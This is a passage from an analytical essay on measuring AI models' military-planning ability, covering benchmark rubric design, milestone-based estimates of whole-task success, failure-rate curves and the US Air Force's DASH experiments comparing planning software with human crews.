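*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) is the closest test of this. It hides logic puzzles in sets of invented letters, receipts and logbooks. One version of the prompt states the question, while the other tells the model only to work out what the documents require it to figure out, and then to do so. Most models' solve rates were 9 to 37 percentage points lower when they had to find the question themselves. Grok 4.6 did equally well with both prompts, and GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher without the stated question. An evaluator therefore cannot correct every model's score for framing by the same amount. Each puzzle has a single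 provable answer, so the test measures whether a model finds the problem but does not cover cases in which experts disagree.

For planning, an evaluator could run each scenario three ways, each in a new conversation. The first prompt asks only for a mission analysis, the second adds the headings, and the third asks directly about the judgement-heavy items. Suppose a model connects civilian protection with the regime's strength in 10% of runs with the first prompt, 15% with the second and 85% with the third. It can make the inference but rarely does so unless asked directly. If the third figure were 20%, it could seldom make the inference even when asked. Tran and colleagues add a caution that applies here too. If a model succeeds only with help, this shows that the particular help worked, and if it fails with help, the help may have been poor.

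The evaluator should also change one thing at a time. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared problems with and without a warning that they might be flawed. It also included a version that told the model to check the problem but kept the original answer options. Without that version, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a model was responding to the instruction or to a new answer option.

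The documents can also give hints. Maloo found a contract file that described certain terms as "Surprisingly loose" and rewrote it to present the terms alone. Real staff papers contain interpretation, so a planning packet without any would be unrealistic. Evaluators only need to check that no document already makes the judgement that an item tests.

The most relevant of the three prompts depends on the claim. A headquarters that gives its officers a template with the same twelve headings will also give it to the model, so the result with headings is the relevant one there. That result would not support a claim that the model can recognise on its own what a crisis requires.

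### Easy items in the average

Suppose a rubric has 80 items with stated answers and 20 that need judgement. A model that passes 95% of the first group and 20% of the second scores 80% overall, which doesn't show that it fails 16 of the 20 judgement items. MA-Bench's mix of items is much better balanced, but the sixteen models still passed only 33% of the inferred positive items, compared with 46% of all positive items.

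Eisner measured how well a test-taker can score without any inference. A program that copied the directly stated facts reached an F1 score of 0.737 for the facts it recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every puzzle and scored 0.680. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.919, the second-highest result, but solved only 22% of the puzzles when the prompt did not state the question.

Evaluators can fix this by reporting each tier separately and setting any pass mark on the inferred items alone. They can also limit the number of easy items, as Maloo does by putting all the checks on stated facts into one of the five mandatory criteria. A version of Eisner's copying program would be useful for planning too. If the evaluator gives the judge the packet itself instead of a brief, every positive item that passes has its answer in the documents, whatever its tier label. This check takes little work and would catch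 many of the doubtful Tier 3 labels.

### Fluent prose and confident mistakes

A well-written brief can persuade a grader that its reasoning is sound. A reader who judged the Gulf Guardian brief by its prose would find nothing wrong with it. Maloo reports that models that miss the problem often write more to compensate, and describes 3,000-word versions of the wrong analysis. Yes-or-no items offer some protection because the grader has to find a particular statement, but longer briefs still have an advantage. Without the word limit, models that wrote more tended to score higher on MA-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between average length and score. The correlation was 0.26 with the limit. Some of this advantage is fair because a longer brief may contain more of what the staff needs, but commanders have limited time to read it.

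Negative items penalise confident mistakes such as the overstated attribution in Jagged Anvil, which takes nine points off a brief however well it reads. A brief that never mentions the attribution also avoids the mistake, so the evaluator should pair the negative item with a positive one that such a brief would fail, such as "Does the brief state that the attribution is an assessment with moderate confidence?" The evaluator can also report how often a model makes the mistake among only the briefs that discuss the attribution, which is a better measure of how it handles uncertainty.

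### Checklists that reward mention over priority

A commander needs to know which two or three risks could make the operation fail, but a brief that lists forty risks in no particular order can pass every item on risk. MA-Bench's word limit forces some selection, but a brief gets the same credit for the decisive risk wherever it appears.

Medical schools have long debated whether examiners should grade clinical skills with checklists or broader ratings. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* cites growing evidence that ratings of whole areas of competence are more reliable than checklists and separate stronger trainees from weaker ones more accurately, though it concludes that no method is best for every examination. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to show why someone performed poorly, while overall ratings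 are open to bias.

The evidence is mixed, however. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians who performed heart scans, both methods distinguished levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. The study suggests this may be because its checklist used a five-point scale, while most checklists use yes or no. MA-Bench uses yes or no, so the older criticism may well apply to it. An evaluator could keep the checklist items and also ask planners to rate how well each brief sets priorities.

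Forced choices test priorities more directly. After the model has written its brief, the evaluator might ask:

- The commander can get an answer to only one of two questions before making a recommendation: whether the *Nimitz* group will be available, or whether the partners have agreed terms. Which should the staff pursue, and why?

Random guessing would match the preferred answer half the time, so the model should get credit only if its reason links the information to the decision. Reversing the order of the options in half the runs guards against the model favoring whichever comes first. If planners disagree on the answer, either choice can pass with a sound reason. Because the question points the model to two things that matter, it has to come after the brief and be scored separately.

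### Letting a panel accept several answers

Medicine also has a test format for questions on which experts disagree. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a test that measures how closely a candidate's judgements match those of a panel of experts. The candidate reads a case and a possible explanation, is given new information, and states how that information changes the likelihood of the explanation. The credit for an answer is usually the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

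Suppose that in Jagged Anvil a new report places the suspected militia's boats far from the attack. Ten planners rate how this affects the attribution:

| Answer | Planners who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 3 | 0.50 |
| Less likely | 6 | 1.00 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely, or much more likely | 0 | 0 |

A model that finds the attribution much less likely gets half the credit, where an ordinary key would give it none.

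Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues gave a script concordance test to 155 people (*The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, 2009). Students scored an average of 51.6, doctors in specialist training 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Scores rose with experience, as they should. But the gap between trainees and specialists was much smaller than the gap between students and trainees, so the test may measure basic medical knowledge more than mature judgement. The researchers cut the test from 90 questions to 70 after people had taken it, which may have widened the gaps.

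*ER-Reason* (2025) adapts the format to language models, using notes from real emergency-room cases. Two physicians rated each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. This gives an unambiguous answer key but loses the format's main advantage, because a model that agrees with the outvoted physician is marked wrong. For planning, it would be better to keep the full spread of answers and have the panel remove only those that nobody can defend.

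### Sound judgements that the rubric missed

Panels and rubrics both give higher scores to answers that agree with the people who made them. If a brief on Gulf Guardian warned that refugees could reach the Bahamas before the two governments had agreed any terms, and no expert had thought of this, the warning would score nothing. Under a word limit, it would also take up space that the model could have used for a listed item. The risk is greater for stronger models, because a model that plans better than the people who wrote the rubric will make more points that are not on their list.

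The usual way of running the test may also hide some judgements. *TIDE* (2026), a method for finding unstated problems in documents, is based on the observation that when a model lists all the problems in one pass, the obvious ones crowd out the subtler ones. *TIDE* therefore has the model search repeatedly. The model must describe each problem, identify the documents that support it and propose an action. With this format, planners could also assess a judgement that no rubric item covers, by checking the evidence and deciding whether the action makes sense.

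An evaluator can have planners read a sample of briefs alongside the packet, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark every sound judgement missing from the rubric. If they find one such judgement per twenty briefs, the rubric is probably good enough. If they find three per brief, the models' scores are too low. The evaluator should add the missing judgements to the next version of the rubric and regrade every model against it, or the models whose briefs inspired the new items would have an unfair advantage.

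### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In some fields, underrating a model is more dangerous than overrating it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) criticise safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a limit on the risk. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. The reasoning behind these assessments is that if dangerous work depends on such knowledge, a model that can only produce text should be of limited help.

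Brent and McKelvey dispute this with a historical case in which an extremist completed complex technical work, and with past efforts to write down the steps of difficult procedures. They use these to identify elements of success that a model can convey in words. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that assessments based on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks create a false sense of security, and they want benchmarks built from the structure of the task.

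Assessors should test whether a skill can be put into words before assuming that it cannot. The interviews with surgeons showed that, when asked, experts can describe some but not all of what they leave out at first.

The evidence that models already give enough help is weaker. We cannot tell from one success how many other people tried and failed. Accurate instructions are also not enough for success, because somebody has to follow them. People who know a subject well enough to check a model's answers also know what to ask, and may supply framing that a novice would lack. To test whether that framing matters, an evaluator would have to compare novices who choose their own questions with novices who receive an expert's list.

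The same dispute can arise over military planning, where an officer may insist that judgement comes only from years on a staff and that no test of a model can capture it. But if a model reliably makes the Gulf Guardian inference when someone asks the right question, a militia with one planner competent enough to ask that question could gain a great deal. A regulator should therefore give most weight to the results with full guidance. A headquarters whose officers would not know what to ask should rely on the results without guidance.

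## Estimating success on the whole task from its parts

A regulator or a headquarters usually wants to know how often a model would produce a sound plan from start to finish without help. The most direct method is to let the model try many times and count the successes. This is slow when success is rare and each attempt takes hours to run and grade, so evaluators often test the steps separately and use the results to calculate the chance of completing the whole task.

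### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a model has to carry out five steps of the Joint Planning Process: analyse the mission, develop courses of action, wargame them, compare them and write the order. Let $M_i$ mean that the model passes step $i$. If a plan can succeed only by passing all five in this order, the chance of finishing is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_5 \mid M_1, \dots, M_4),$$

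where $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of passing step 2 after passing step 1. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their milestone method on this formula in 2024. The evaluator starts the model at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, runs it there many times, and multiplies the pass rates.

If each of five steps has a pass rate of 0.5, the chance of passing all five is $0.5^5$, or 0.031, so the evaluator needs about 32 full attempts per success. A hundred full attempts would give about three successes, with a 4% chance of none. Most of the effort goes into attempts that fail early, and only about six of the hundred reach the last step having passed the first four.

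The evaluator could instead run each step 100 times. If the steps are equally long, these 500 short runs take about as long as 100 full attempts, but they test every step properly. The standard error of the estimated chance of finishing falls from 0.017 to 0.007. The evaluator would need about 600 full attempts to get an equally precise estimate.

This formula does not apply to the pass rates for MA-Bench's twelve headings, because a brief can pass the items under one heading even if it failed those under the previous one.

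### A test of the milestone method

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the method's estimates with directly measured success rates on ten short computer tasks, each with two to eight milestones. In one task, the agent follows a trail of text files, each containing a puzzle that leads to the next. Agents built on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 made 100 full attempts at every task and 100 attempts at every milestone. For each milestone after the first, every attempt continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

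The agents had to submit intermediate answers along the way. When the researchers counted a full attempt as a success only if every answer was right and in the right order, the measured rate fell inside the estimated interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates fell outside it, all on the high side. These are five of the tasks, graded on the final answer:

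| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the interval | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the trail of puzzles | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Write scripts that use each other's output | 76% | 67% | 75% | 14% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

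The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, by an average of 14 percentage points. The measured rates have sampling error, and two of the seven misses are small enough to be chance, but the other five leave little doubt that the estimate tends to be too low.

The method underestimates success because it counts only one route to the answer. In the puzzle trail, 79% of the attempts ended with the right answer, but only 46% also got every intermediate answer right. The other 33% made a mistake on the expected path but still reached the right answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps follow one another closely, and they expect a larger gap in complex work, such as a program with several bugs that a person could fix in any order.

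Planning has the same flexibility. A staff that misses a restraint during mission analysis may notice it while wargaming and go back to correct the analysis, but it would already have failed a milestone test at the first step.

### Counting an expert's hints

If the model never passes one of the milestones, the product is zero, and Phuong and colleagues turn to a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, it generates $N$ possible continuations. Software sorts them by the probability that the model assigned to them, and an expert goes down the list and picks the first one that should make progress. If the expert picks number $i$, the step counts as having a probability of

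$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)},$$

which is 1/2 for the first continuation on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimated chance of success is the product over all steps.

The idea resembles importance sampling, a technique for studying rare events. The researcher samples so that the event is more common, then multiplies each outcome by a weight that corrects for this. The correct weight is the outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. At a step where almost any continuation would work, the correct weight is close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2. Ten easy steps therefore reduce the estimate to at most $(1/2)^{10}$, about 0.1%.

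On the doubling task, the agent nearly always succeeded, but the method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%, about what eight first choices in a row would give. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured success rates.

No conversion table can fix the method. As Højmark and colleagues point out, an evaluator could add trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task. Each added step would at least halve the estimate but hardly change the real chance of success. With enough of them, the easy task would get the same estimate as a hard one.

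In planning tasks, the expert may also supply the judgement that the evaluator wanted to measure, for example by picking the continuation that keeps regime-change planning separate from the protective operation.

### When every attempt fails

A model that fails every test at every step may still have a small chance of completing the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on that chance. In one of its examples, a model fails ten times at each of four milestones. If the milestones are equally hard and the model passes each with probability $p$, the chance of 40 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{40}$, which drops to 2.5% at $p = 0.088$. An evaluator can therefore rule out a higher pass rate with 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then at most $0.088^4$, or 0.006%.

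A user may try repeatedly, and the risk then depends on how much progress each failure erases. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the 40 recorded failures imply that the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 tries, counting each attempt at a milestone as one try. If the model keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record implies this for only 10 tries. Planning is usually closer to the second case, because a staff whose course of action fails in the wargame still has its mission analysis.

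The calculation also assumes that, whatever happened earlier in the attempt, the model's chance of passing each milestone is never better in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting points. The tests cannot confirm this, and it is not enough for it to hold on average. Suppose that one time in ten the model finds an approach that works at both of two milestones, and otherwise it fails at both. Each milestone has a pass rate of 10%, so the product is 1%, but the model completes the whole task 10% of the time.

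Researchers have also tried to estimate rare successes directly. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts, although ten trial runs would probably show only failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to how success rates vary across many tasks, and uses it to predict the share of tasks that the model would solve in $k$ attempts. The method also samples the hardest tasks more heavily, because for large $k$ the prediction depends almost entirely on tasks with success rates near zero.

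The method's predictions were closer than those of older methods to the results of 10,000 attempts per task. The method has two drawbacks for planning. It assumes that each attempt starts afresh, which isn't true of a model that learns from its failures. It also predicts a figure for a whole set of tasks, so an evaluator can learn little from it about Gulf Guardian in particular.

Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from the study of rare events in physics and engineering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one such method, adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly keeps the samples that came closest to the rare event and generates new ones from them. The method estimates the probability of individual rare events in a model's behaviour. The importance-sampling estimators that *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden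 Failure Discovery* (2026) summarises likewise deal with the answer to a single query. Evaluators would have to adapt both methods to tasks that take hundreds of actions.

### Steps that start from someone else's work

Suppose a model passes the mission analysis in 90% of attempts. When given an expert's analysis and asked for courses of action, it also passes 90% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated success rate of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for both steps. But if the model passes the second step only 70% of the time when it works from its own passing analyses, the actual rate is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. A gap like this is plausible because passing analyses can still differ in quality. For example, a model's analysis may state a restraint correctly but leave out the reason for it, which the next step may need.

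Experiments on simpler tasks support the concern. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, and edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. Large models that answered without reasoning first were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they made more mistakes as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse as the errors increased.

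That result is only partly reassuring for planning with reasoning models. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not count against a later turn. In planning, early mistakes affect later steps. If the mission analysis omits a restraint, for example, the model can recover it only by going back to the packet.

Steps can also become harder when they belong to a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small reasoning model chains of simple calculations in which each result fed into the next. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it did so in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao posed the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct halfway value, the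 error rate fell to about that of a short task. A milestone test that started at the halfway point would not have measured this extra difficulty.

The error rate per step doesn't rise with task length in every system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step from a random sample of steps in a puzzle, and finds that the error rate hardly changed as the puzzle grew. Its system divides the work into single steps instead of having one agent do the whole task, and planning tasks are hard to divide this way.

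An evaluator can avoid much of the bias by starting each step from the model's own successful work. But if only three runs pass the first step, every later estimate depends on those three.

### Other routes and mixed scenarios

Multiplying the pass rates for milestones underestimates success if a model can also reach a sound plan by other routes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each of two milestones, which gives a 36% chance of success by the expected route. In another 20% of attempts, it misses a milestone but still produces a sound plan, perhaps by drafting a course of action first and discovering the restraints from its flaws. The true success rate is then 56%, so the 36% estimate leaves out more than a third of the successes.

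Pooling easy and hard scenarios also makes the estimate too low. Suppose that a model passes each of five steps in 90% of trials across all scenarios. The product is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. But perhaps it passes every step in half of the scenarios and has an 80% chance per step in the other half. Its true success rate is then

$$\frac{1.0^5 + 0.8^5}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.33}{2} = 0.66.$$

The failures cluster in the hard scenarios, so they spoil fewer plans than they would if they fell at random. The evaluator should multiply the subtask success rates within each scenario and then average the products. With only a few runs per scenario, though, each product will be very uncertain.

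These errors pull in different directions, and their sizes depend on the task, so an evaluator cannot correct for them with a standard margin.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model that does not require anyone to choose the steps. It builds on METR's time horizon. If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task takes a person, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

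$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. This is the milestone product again, with steps that are equally hard for their length.

Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reliability fell somewhat faster than the formula predicts. People did better than it predicts on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may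 be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

Sinha and colleagues derive the same relationship for steps instead of minutes. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. Two models that look almost identical on single steps may therefore differ tenfold in the length of plan they can finish, if they never correct their errors.

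In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes. A $k$ of 1 gives a constant rate, and a lower $k$ means that failures become less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

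The choice of curve strongly affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete reliably. At a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. With a $k$ of 0.6, that length falls to about two minutes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord considers them very uncertain.

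Hamilton's result also does not establish how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 25% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since proved that curves like METR's or Hamilton's cannot even rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

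Repeated runs of the same task help because they show whether a model fails certain tasks consistently or fails all of them occasionally. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate and some evidence of a rising one for a few of the strongest models. This interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, but Zhao's calculation experiment showed that they can be harder. The disagreement is unresolved, and evaluators should not use any of these curves to extrapolate from short planning tasks to long ones.

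Zhao recommends using tasks that begin in the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint fixed in advance. For Gulf Guardian, an evaluator could ask for only a mission analysis in half of the runs and a full plan in the other half, then grade the mission analysis in both. If it is worse in the full plans, the pass rate from the separate test is too high to multiply with the pass rates of the other subtasks.

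### Averages, weakest steps and finished attempts

Many evaluators do not calculate a probability and simply combine the step scores by some rule. Different rules can give very different impressions of the same results:

| Pass rates of five steps | Average | Weakest step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 for four steps, 0.2 for the other | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

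An average, such as MA-Bench's weighted score, lets high scores on some steps offset a failure on another. It roughly tracks how much work remains, so it suits a headquarters whose officers will repair the draft, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can complete the whole task unaided.

A weakest-step rule uses the lowest pass rate among the steps as the estimate for the whole task. This is an upper limit, because a plan that needs every step cannot succeed more often than its weakest step. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. If each of five steps fails in 10% of full attempts, the model completes between 50% and 90% of attempts, depending on how often the failures occur in the same attempt. The product of the five pass rates, 59%, is the right estimate only if the failures are independent.

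The lowest of many scores is also partly due to bad luck. If a model has a 70% pass rate on each of twelve steps and the evaluator runs each step ten times, there is an 86% chance that at least one step scores 50% or less. The evaluator should rerun the weakest step before reporting its score.

Counting finished attempts avoids all these assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported both finished attempts and average steps completed for a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model averaged 16 steps.

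The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but finished the whole task in only 30% of attempts. Treating 69% as the pass rate for each step would give an even worse estimate of success on the whole task, because $0.69^{32}$ is less than one in 100,000. Together, the two published figures imply that the three finished attempts contributed 96 of the 220 completed steps, so the other seven reached about 18 steps on average.

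Counting finished attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate when there are just ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but this comparison alone is not enough to show that the newer version was better. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each attempt and can reveal progress before a model has finished once.

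Ackerman and colleagues give an example of how a total score can leave out where a model succeeds and fails. Two models answer 100 questions about biological threats, divided into ten groups of ten. One model gets 40 right, with four in every group. The other gets 50 right, answering every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five.

In their example, the groups stand for different aspects of risk. If they were instead ten necessary tasks that each required ten correct answers, the model with 50 correct answers could fully support five tasks and the model with 40 could support none. The model with 50 would be far more useful to a user who already has help with the other five tasks, but neither would be enough for a user who depends entirely on the model. A model could even fail 75% of the questions in a test and still be dangerous, if its answers to the other 25% together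 explained how to carry out one critical task.

### Parts that pass but do not fit together

Correct answers do not guarantee that the work will succeed, even when they cover every group. Ackerman and colleagues told their question writers that each question should be necessary for its task but need not be sufficient. Similarly, a plan can fail even if each part is sound on its own, because the parts may conflict.

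Suppose that a plan for Gulf Guardian assigns four ships to enforcing the no-fly zone and four to carrying refugees. A grader who checks each section separately against the force's five ships would pass both, even though together they need eight. Another plan might state correctly that the partner governments have not yet agreed terms, then choose a course of action that uses their airfields on the first day. The assumption is reasonable and the course of action may be workable, but the course of action depends on an agreement that the plan treats as uncertain.

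A list of separate items misses such conflicts unless an expert has foreseen them. Twelve headings make 66 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more parts. Adding items also cannot solve the problem when each step starts from a reference solution. The model's course of action then fits the expert's mission analysis, and its order fits the expert's course of action, so the evaluator has no complete plan by the model to check for contradictions.

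The evaluator can treat consistency between the parts as a separate step. If the five steps are independent and each passes 90% of the time, and 80% of the plans whose parts all pass are also consistent, the chance of success is $0.9^5 \times 0.8$, or about 0.47. The evaluator has to measure that 80% on full attempts in which one run produced all the parts. To check consistency, a planner would trace each ship, date and assumption through the whole plan and confirm that no two sections use it in incompatible ways.

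## Checking subtask scores against human planners and finished work

Checking a plan for consistency cannot show whether a good test score goes with good planning. That takes evidence from outside the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. For a planning test, an evaluator can look for this evidence in three places:

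| Check | Question | A result that would count against the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Do planners who did not write the list accept it? | They name important judgements that the list lacks |
| Human scores | Do people score on it as their experience suggests? | Junior officers score as high as experienced planners |
| Finished work | Do briefs with higher scores turn out to be better? | Planners would rather work from the low-scoring briefs |

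A test can pass one check and fail the others. For example, planners may approve a list that any junior officer can satisfy by copying from the orders. Experienced planners may outscore juniors only because they know what belongs under each heading, even if their briefs are no more useful.

Most benchmark developers skip at least one of the checks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so practice may have changed since, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

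Expert planners reviewed MA-Bench's rubrics before the researchers froze them. The benchmark also reports uncertainty, with 95% intervals that reach about 0.08 either side of a model's score, so models next to each other in the ranking may be equally good. Nobody has run the other two checks. Agreement between the benchmark's judge and the planners cannot replace them, because a score can be reproducible and still cover too little of the ability in question, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out.

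The best model on MA-Bench, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Without human scores, nobody knows whether an experienced staff would get 60% or 95% under the same word limit. Without ratings of the finished briefs, nobody knows whether a brief that scores 62% would help a staff more than one that scores 53%.

### Software against military crews

The US Air Force compared planning software with people in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The trade news site Executive Gov reported that crews in the first experiment worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Some of the improvement with the software may therefore have come from practice. Having half of the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software.

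For DASH-2, seven teams of developers had two weeks to build tools for the single task of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone else had identified. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Each course of action therefore took people about 5.3 minutes and the software about 0.8 seconds, a 400-fold difference.

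Some of the fast plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the programme, said the plans contained subtle errors, such as overlooking which kind of sensor suits the weather. The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be right if the human plans also had flaws.

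The eight seconds cover only the time the software took to produce the options. Two firms' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, each problem would have about 90 invalid solutions. Checking all 300 at a minute each would take five hours. A crew that needs only one good option would need to check fewer than two on average, but only if it can recognise subtle errors.

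DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. In the result that attracted the most attention, 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). People took about 19 minutes, and the software less than one.

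### What the 97% and the 48% compare

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. They differed in several ways:

| | People | Best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Read about 20 pages beforehand and often forgot parts of them | Had the same material, which its developers had cleaned and converted |
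| Experience | Mostly trained for air operations, but faced problems that also involved ships and electronic warfare | No training in joint operations either |
| Pressure | One hour for the problems, with deliberate stress | Unaffected by stress |
| Whose result counts | The crews in general | The best of several tools |

The cleaned data matter most for any claim about the software's judgement. The winning firm had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Deciding what a vague sentence in the commander's guidance means for a table of weapons is part of planning, and people did at least some of that work in advance. A fairer comparison would give the crews the same cleaned tables, with a search function.

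Reporting only the best tool's score also overstates how well the software performs. If seven tools are equally good, 80% of each tool's options are viable, and graders check 20 options per tool, there is a 39% chance that at least one tool scores 95% or higher by luck. Such luck is very unlikely to turn 48% into 97% unless the graders checked only a few options. But neither account reports how many options the two percentages are based on, or whether the graders knew which options came from software.

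The simulation could not fully include weather, so operators added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 was about weather, so the best tool might do worse than 97% if it had to work from real forecasts.

In DASH-3, the tools carried out one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan, and nobody measured the other twelve. If each step independently succeeded 97% of the time, only 67% of plans would complete all 13 without a failure. The participants also received the commander's intent and a problem to solve, so DASH-3 didn't test whether people or software can work out what the problem is, which MA-Bench covers.

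The result is still useful to some readers because battle managers do face unfamiliar problems under pressure, when software that retains its full briefing has an advantage. A rushed crew is the right baseline if a headquarters wants options within a minute during a crisis. But a claim that software plans better than trained staff should be tested against people who know this kind of operation and have time to think. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

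How much the experiment reveals about language models is also unclear. The Air Force did not name the firms, and the reports mostly refer to algorithms and AI tools. Ohlund mentioned language models when discussing hallucination (the invention of false content), which his team did not observe. Some of the tools probably used language models, but the reports do not identify which, so the 97% cannot be treated as a language model's score.

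In May 2026, the same programme ran an experiment that combined several firms' tools, which is closer to a test of a whole plan. Ohlund says in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) that decisions seem to have become much faster, though data analysis is continuing. A later DASH put a member of the Space Force in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports workload data suggesting that air and space operators face similar demands. Speed and workload are worth measuring, but DASH-2 showed that options produced quickly may not work.

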